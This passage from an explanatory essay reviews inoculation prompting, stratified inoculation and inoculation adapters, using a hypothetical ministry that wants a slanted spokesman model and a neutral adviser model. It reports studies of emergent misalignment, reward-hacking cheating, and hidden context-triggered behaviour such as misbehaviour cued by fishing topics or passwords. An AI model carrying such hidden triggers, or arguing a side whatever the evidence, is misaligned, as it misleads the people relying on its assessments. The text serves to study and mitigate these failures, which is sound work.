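Here *s* is how often the original model shows a trait under ordinary prompts, *e* is how often it shows the trait when given the instruction, and *t* is the level the training examples push it toward. The constant *k* is the share of the training effect that carries over to ordinary prompts, and *s*′ is how often the trained model shows the trait under those prompts.

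As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of a model's ordinary answers are slanted, and training without an added instruction raises this to 90 percent. If the instruction already makes 70 percent of answers slanted before training, reaching 90 percent adds only 20 points. If half of that increase transfers to ordinary prompts, 10 + 0.5 × 20, or 20 percent, of ordinary answers end up slanted.

Half may be optimistic. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, covering traits such as brevity, playfulness and scepticism, Wichers and colleagues found that *k* was usually close to 1, which would leave the trait at 30 percent. Under their model, training can also overshoot. If the instruction elicits 100 percent and the examples show only 90, training pushes the trait down, and with *k* at 1 it ends at zero. They saw a case of overshooting in the same test. A ministry that instructed its AI to be more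 slanted than the ministry's columns were might therefore end up with an adviser that understates the state's case.

Inoculating against one trait can also keep a model from learning related ones. When the team inoculated against playfulness, the model failed to learn empathy, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic. Similarly, the ministry's model could fail to learn some of the accurate information about the dispute that the ministry hoped it would pick up from the columns.

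### An instruction for the press office

The ministry could begin each of its 5,000 training examples with an instruction to argue the state's side as strongly as possible, whatever the evidence. The researchers discard the instruction after training, but the ministry would keep it for press work and leave it out only for the adviser. It wouldn't matter to the ministry that the instruction brings the advocacy back, as long as nothing else does.

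The training instruction needs careful wording. When Wichers and colleagues told the model to praise the user, the trained model praised users less but still agreed with their wrong answers. An instruction to "write like a spokesman" might likewise keep the columns' tone out of the adviser's memo but leave the forecast at 30 percent. The instruction should probably cover the judgment as well, by telling the model to treat the closure as lawful whatever it would otherwise conclude. That would make it more like the instruction to pretend, which stopped models from believing planted claims. Even then, a one-word change can matter, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

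A general instruction may also leave a specific slant in place. When Tan and colleagues inoculated models with the "malicious, evil" prompt, the models lost their broad misalignment but still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent. The team suggests this happened because the prompt described the broad behaviour and not the narrow one. If the ministry's instruction only called the model a partisan, training might not make the model favour the state in border disputes, but it could still make the model overrate the closure, which is the adviser's concern.

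The ministry can at least compare instructions before it pays for any training. Wichers and colleagues found that in four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the bad habit from the original model tended to work better in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the original model hadn't learned to follow instructions, so no instruction drew out the habit and they couldn't be compared this way.

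In the team's preliminary experiments, inoculation's protection seemed to weaken with longer training, and a ministry would probably train for a long time to get a spokesman that keeps to its position when challenged. The team also found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked.

Both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has since used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where it reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75 to 90 percent, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But in reinforcement learning the instruction also affects which responses the model tries, so a model playing a spokesman and told to disregard the evidence may invent more catch figures, which the training could then reward.

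### Advocacy that waits for a cue

A model can pass a general test after inoculation and still misbehave when a question resembles its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisonous fish recipes, and it misbehaved only when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. They found similar hidden behaviour after three common remedies.

One remedy is to dilute the bad data. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent for a mixture with only 20 percent insecure code.

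Later corrective training on 10,000 ordinary conversations worked better. It left 0.41 percent of the model's answers misaligned under the coding prompt, which was about ten times the rate without the prompt but still very low.

With inoculation, the cues were harder to predict. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers even when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography while instructing them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but some did when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

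An adviser might begin by asking the model for an honest assessment. Such reminders did little to help law students who had just argued a case assess it honestly, and in an inoculated model they could even trigger advocacy.

The subject of her question is probably a bigger problem. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit its training data partly by changing its general tendencies and partly by learning tendencies tied to features of the context. In the ministry's data, the instruction to argue and the closure always occur together, so training could tie the advocacy to either one. If the advocacy is tied to the closure, the model will argue the ministry's case whenever the adviser mentions the closure, even without the instruction. Adding neutral answers about taxes or school meals wouldn't fix this, because the subject would still distinguish the columns from everything else,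 as it did with the fish recipes.

Unlike a developer who doesn't know that bad examples have slipped into the training data, the ministry knows what its columns say, so it can guess many of the cues. It should ask the model neutral questions about the closure, using the columns' own phrases, under several system prompts that include requests for honesty. It would learn very little from a good score on a general test of truthfulness.

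The source of the training text also seems to matter. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions incorrectly, then trained GPT-4.1 on one model's answers or the other's, with the instruction included. When given the same instruction after training, GPT-4.1 produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time if trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent if trained on Qwen's. The version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment when given harmless prompts worded similarly to the instruction.

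Written reasoning helped a third model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Its rate under the instruction fell from 18.4 to 3.1 percent when the training answers came with reasoning, which could include an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. It fell only to 6.3 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

The ministry could therefore train its model on columns the model drafts itself, with reasoning that notes what each column leaves out, instead of on press officers' replies. This isn't dependable, because Qwen3-32B gained little from training on its own text. The researchers also counted harmful answers to unrelated questions but did not report whether the models went back to answering trivia correctly without the instruction, which is closer to what the adviser needs to know.

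### Teaching the model when not to argue

If the model can't tell whether the instruction or the subject calls for advocacy, the ministry can add training examples that discuss the subject neutrally. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested such a method, stratified inoculation. They assumed that only 5 percent of the training examples showed the useful skill without the bad habit. They put varied ordinary prompts before these clean examples, including some that forbade the habit, and repeated the examples until they made up 25 percent of the training. The rest had the usual inoculation prompt. In a training run of 5,000 examples, the ministry would use 250 neutral answers five times each, alongside 3,750 columns.

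The researchers tried this on six combinations of a model, a useful trait and a bad one, such as technical vocabulary taught together with reckless financial advice. In all six, the bad trait appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation when the prompt didn't ask for it. On average, the models also kept more of the useful trait. The test questions were new but of the same kind as those in training, so a model trained on reckless financial advice was asked about money. This is the inoculation experiment most similar to asking an advocate for a neutral view of its own case.

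The varied prompts seem to account for part of the improvement. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt worked better than ordinary inoculation but worse than stratified inoculation. Under a standard helpful-assistant prompt, stratified inoculation did about as well as training on clean examples alone, but it did somewhat worse over a wider range of prompts.

Mistakenly sorting bad examples in with the clean ones made the habit appear much more often, while the reverse mistake did little harm. The ministry should therefore drop any neutral answer it has doubts about. That may be difficult, because the officials who know the case best are defending it, and people's forecasts tend to lean toward the side they argue. The model's answers from before the advocacy training would be a safer source, as would analyses of finished arbitrations.

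Neutral training answers about the closure itself could also teach the model a fixed forecast. If 250 of them put the state's chance of losing at 60 percent, the model may later repeat that figure to the adviser, whatever the merits of the case. The ministry could limit these answers to both sides' arguments and use numerical forecasts only for decided cases.

After stratified inoculation, a model still shows the bad habit when someone asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained versions that required a password in the request. The inoculation prompt brought out much less of the habit with a wrong or missing password than with the right one. The ministry's press software could add the password automatically, and its other systems could remove it from every request. But each example in their training data had one skill and at most one bad habit. A real column may combine a confident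 tone, a missing fact and a doubtful reading of the treaty, and the researchers don't know how well the method works on such mixtures.

### Weights that the ministry can remove

Another refinement replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. In the most common kind, called LoRA, a layer that used to compute *Wx* computes

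*Wx* + *BAx*,

where *x* is the layer's input, *W* is its original table of weights, and *A* and *B* are much smaller. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of a typical size adds about 262,000, or 1.6 percent. Removing the adapter restores the original layer exactly.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter only on examples of the unwanted behaviour. They attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which mixes wanted and unwanted behaviour. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second one to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

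The ministry could train the first adapter on one-sided columns about other countries' disputes and the second on its own columns. Riché and colleagues found that an adapter trained on text from an unrelated source worked about as well as one trained on text that closely matched the task.

The adapters did well in two cases where inoculation prompting did poorly because instructions didn't produce the behavior. Some models refuse to write hate speech even when told to, and none of the instructions could make a model use a cipher it had never learned. The adapters also don't need an instruction, whose wording might later act as a cue. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting had left unexpected triggers, the researchers found no new ones after using the basic adapter. An automated search on two of those set-ups also found none, though neither check could cover every possible prompt.

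However, the basic adapter also suppressed more of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Two other versions, which learn when to reduce the adapter's influence, kept more of that behaviour, but some of the unexpected triggers came back. Averaged over nine set-ups, the adapters offered better trade-offs than inoculation prompting, but the uncertainty is too large to say how much better.

The method would also give the ministry only an adviser. The finished model should have learned useful material from the columns without their slant, so it would make a poor spokesman. The ministry could try putting the discarded adapter back for press work, but Riché and colleagues did not test this.

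### Simpler ways to separate the two jobs

With inoculation, training on the columns still changes the weights the model uses to answer the adviser, but the method tries to limit the effect. The ministry has simpler options, most of which don't train those weights on the columns at all.

| Choice | Weights that answer the adviser | Evidence | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesman's system prompt, with no training | Original | Original weights by design; others have tested prompted models for persuasion | Columns left in the conversation |
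| Detachable adapter trained on the columns | Original, once someone removes the adapter | Original weights by design; otherwise a proposal | Someone forgets to remove it |
| Paired advocacy and neutral answers | Trained on both | Stratified inoculation, with other traits | Slanted "neutral" examples and unknown cues |
| Two separate models | Never trained on the columns by the ministry | A proposal | An official asks the wrong model |

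None of the inoculation studies trained a model to argue for a state or compared these four choices. The traits they studied included writing in Spanish, flattery, abuse and dangerous advice. Under the two choices marked "by design", the columns cannot change the adviser's answers because she is using the original weights. An experiment would be needed to show how good a spokesman each choice produces.

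**A system prompt alone** takes the fewest resources, and it may be enough. In the experiment with 77,000 people in the UK, models were persuasive without persuasion training. Of the two methods meant to make them more persuasive, only the one that left their weights unchanged clearly helped.

The simple model of inoculation supports the same conclusion. Inoculation works best when the instruction already produces nearly as much advocacy as the training examples contain. In the invented example, the instruction supplies 70 of the 90 points before any training. A ministry that finds an excellent inoculation prompt may therefore be able to use the prompted model as its spokesman without training it. Training could still add something the prompt doesn't, such as the ministry's house style or firmer responses to hostile questions, so the ministry should compare the prompted and trained models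 before deciding.

**A detachable adapter** makes sense if the trained spokesman proves clearly better. The press office would use the model with the adapter, and the adviser would use it without. This is a simpler use of adapters than the one Riché and colleagues tested, since training on the columns would change only weights that the adviser never uses. The ministry would have to keep an unmerged copy of the model, because engineers sometimes merge an adapter into the main weights to make a model run faster. The ministry could check the adviser's version by confirming that it gives the same word probabilities as the original model on a fixed set of questions.

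**Paired training** uses one set of weights for both jobs. Each question appears twice in the training data, once with the spokesman's instruction and a column as the answer, and once without the instruction and with a balanced assessment. Stratified inoculation is the nearest test, although its clean examples were a small minority and its traits had nothing to do with states. The Gemini model is also encouraging, because it trained in both roles and became more accurate as a solver while learning to attack solutions as a critic. Paired training is the riskiest of the four choices for the adviser, since the columns still change the weights she relies on. The ministry would choose it mainly if it could run only one fixed set of weights, for example because a supplier won't let it switch adapters on and off.

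**Two separate models** divide the roles most clearly, and officials can see which one they are using. The ministry still has to keep the columns out of the adviser's conversations. It also has to replace the adviser's model from time to time, and a newer one may have been trained on web data that includes the ministry's published columns, just as existing models have been trained on Chinese state media. Keeping an older model avoids this, but its training data won't include recent rulings. The adviser can supply those, along with both sides' legal filings.
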